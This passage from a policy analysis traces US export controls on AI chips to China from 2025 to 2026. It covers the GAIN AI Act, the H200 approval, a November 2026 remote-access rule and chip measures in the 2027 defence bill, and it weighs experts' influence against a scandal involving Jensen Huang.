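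MacKenzie reports in *National Security Leaders Urge Congress to Pass GAIN AI Act* that a coalition of experts and former officials asked congressional leaders to pass the Act as part of the annual defence bill. The signatories included McGuire, as well as Cass, Pottinger, Baker and Feith, who had all signed the July letter. They wrote the letter in the week Trump discussed chip sales with Xi Jinping. The Senate had already put the Act in its version of the bill, so the letter wasn't the reason for its inclusion. The letter was meant to keep the Act in the bill, but it failed. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Nvidia lobbied to have the Act removed, with the White House's support. Banks, the Act's sponsor, later told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it.

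In December 2025 Trump allowed H200 sales to China despite objections from Pottinger, Buchanan, the Heritage Foundation and others. This was the experts' most serious defeat, because the H200 is far more powerful than the H20.

The experts may still have influenced the conditions on chip sales to China. The January 2026 requirement that these sales not delay US orders is close to what the GAIN AI Act would have imposed. Officials could have thought of this themselves, since the chip shortage was an obvious objection to the sales. But the Act had been before Congress for months, and borrowing from it would have been an easy way to answer critics.

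The H200 decision has so far mattered less than either side expected. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) notes that the chip's sales in China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Faisal adds that Nvidia has since stopped selling it there under licence. Beijing's reluctance to let companies buy the chips probably did more to keep those sales low than any advice from US experts.

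### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The experts had asked for limits on remote access long before the government imposed them. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* reports that on 12 January 2026, ten months before the rule, the House passed a bill that would have given BIS clear authority to regulate access over a network. Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, written while that bill was pending, called cloud access "a path of least resistance" for buyers who could not import chips. FDD Action's letter followed in June.

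FDD Action wanted a ban on rentals to Chinese-affiliated companies, but the rule only requires licences for rentals to large ones. Another part of the rule addresses Feith's worry about Chinese orders to TSMC and Samsung. Morrison Foerster explains that chip factories must presume that certain advanced chips from unapproved designers are controlled, and that the new rule leaves the factories fewer ways to show otherwise.

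According to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, White House and intelligence officials had also been pressing Commerce to act against Megaspeed since autumn 2025. Lutnick and his advisers refused because they feared escalating the trade war. Commerce had not added any company to the Entity List in more than a year. Trump approved action against suspected chip diversion in May, in August and on 5 November 2026, but Curi and Caputo's sources say Lutnick kept delaying.

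These accounts rely on anonymous officials, some of whom were presumably Lutnick's rivals. The Commerce Department denied that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had confronted Lutnick over Megaspeed. But Bessent said on television that the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had favoured blacklisting the company "for months" (Mollman 2026, *Trump's inner circle throws Howard Lutnick under the bus*).

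The Bureau of Industry and Security released the new rule on 15 November. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the NSC. That is an odd thing for an agency to announce, and it supports the reports that Commerce's leaders had resisted.

The internal campaign relied at least partly on secret intelligence. In May, Trump and other officials received a classified memo about Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang. Published research on smuggling and remote access may have helped officials decide what to put in the rule, but it probably was not why Bessent and his colleagues confronted Lutnick.

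### The chip measures in the 2027 defence bill

The best recent case for the experts' influence is the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. In June 2026, Feith and FDD Action both called for the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that by mid-July lawmakers were moving to put all three into the bill. In August, Hammond and his allies asked House leaders to accept them.

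The order of events does not prove that the letters worked, because all three measures had already passed a House committee by large margins, and one dated from May 2025. The experts had more effect on what the bills contain. Location verification, for example, appeared in IAPS's 2024 paper before BIS, and then Senator Cotton, took it up. Other specialists were also working on the idea, but Congress probably would not have had it without this research.

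On 3 September, a coalition led by the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, urged Congress to keep the Chip Security Act out of the defence bill, arguing that foreign buyers would distrust US products. Roll Call reported on 23 September that Senate Republicans had nonetheless agreed to include the chip bills in a large package of amendments.

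The defence bill then stalled for reasons unrelated to chips. In July the House had passed its version by only 216 votes to 212, with most Democrats objecting to the war in Iran, according to Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate version for the same reason.

Congress returned to the bill after the November elections. Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker who had to agree to the chip measures. He agreed on 3 December, shortly before he opened the hearing with Jensen Huang.

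The House released the final text on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld reported that the House could vote that week, and by 9 December Congress was on track to pass the bill within days. The bill would still need the president's signature. According to McGuire, it would make Commerce require licences for remote access, in addition to the 18-month ban on the most advanced chips. The bill therefore covers four of the five subjects in FDD Action's letter, at least in part. The fifth, distillation, does not appear in the published summaries.

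The experts did not get everything they wanted on those four subjects. In the MATCH Act, for example, negotiators replaced a complete ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a licence requirement. Faisal says Congress would have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, a power that Banks's summary of the bill does not list. Shepardson and Freifeld also say the bill would give Congress power over chip exports.

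| Decision | What experts asked for | What the government did | What else pushed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 rule | Controls on chipmaking tools, with some chip sales continuing | Restricted tools and advanced AI chips | Trump's earlier measures against Huawei, tension over Taiwan |
| October 2023 rule | Fixes for gaps in the first rule | Set new limits that caught the A800 and H800 | Nvidia's new chips, pressure from Congress |
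| H20 block, April 2025 | Limits on chips that are strong at inference | Required a licence, which halted sales | DeepSeek's success |
| H20 reversal, July 2025 | A renewed block | Allowed sales, then asked for a 15% cut | Nvidia's access to Trump, talks on rare earths |
| GAIN AI Act, 2025 | US customers first | Left it out of the defence bill | Nvidia's lobbying, White House opposition |
| H200 approval, December 2025 | No sales | Allowed sales with a 25% surcharge, and added conditions in January | Nvidia's lobbying, the administration's softer policy on China |
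| Remote access rule, November 2026 | A ban on Chinese rentals | Required licences for large rentals | The scandal, pressure from the Treasury and other departments |
| Defence bill for 2027 | Five measures, including strict limits on chips and tools | Released a text with softer versions of most of them | The scandal, support from both parties |

### Whether the scandal caused the tightening

The scandal over Jensen Huang may have caused the events of November and December. The Wall Street Journal wrote that Huang's departure was "giving new momentum" to people who wanted tighter limits on business with China, as quoted in Political Wire's *Jensen Huang Saga Has Reinvigorated the China Hawks* (2026). Shepardson and Freifeld also say the three chip measures gained momentum after the revelations.

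The speed of events supports this account. Caputo and Curi's sources could point to nothing that Trump's first two approvals had produced. After the scandal broke, the rule on remote access appeared within ten days of his third approval. Commerce used a procedure that let it skip the usual prior public comment (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Eight days after the announcement, BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List.

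The other explanation is that the scandal created an opportunity to advance existing proposals, which is how Scissors and Wong presented it to Congress in November. The dates support this explanation of what the measures contain. Lawmakers had written all three chip bills months before the scandal, and the Senate had agreed in September to include them. The remote access rule runs to 132 pages, which officials could hardly have drafted in ten days, so they probably had much of it ready. Morrison Foerster say people following the subject had expected some of its changes but not others.

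The MATCH Act is especially good evidence for this second explanation because it concerns Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines, which have nothing to do with Megaspeed or Nvidia's sales. Lawmakers reacting only to the scandal would have had little reason to restrict those machines. They did so because the Act's supporters had already prepared the text and won a committee vote.

But a place in the Senate's bill did not guarantee passage. The GAIN AI Act got that far in 2025 before Nvidia and the White House stopped it. Committee votes gave the 2026 measures a better chance even before the scandal, but Scott's late approval suggests that their passage was still uncertain. Nvidia had much less influence once senators of both parties were questioning its chief executive about Chinese intelligence.

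The experts deserve more credit for the new policy's content than for its timing. Congress would probably have passed some of these measures eventually without the scandal, but perhaps not all three, and perhaps not in 2026. If the experts had not already made their proposals, the scandal would probably have led only to hearings, the blacklisting of Megaspeed and a hurried rule on smuggling.

The experts did not reverse the decision they had opposed most strongly in 2025, even though the scandal helped their case. The final bill, like the November rule, lets BIS license H200s for China.
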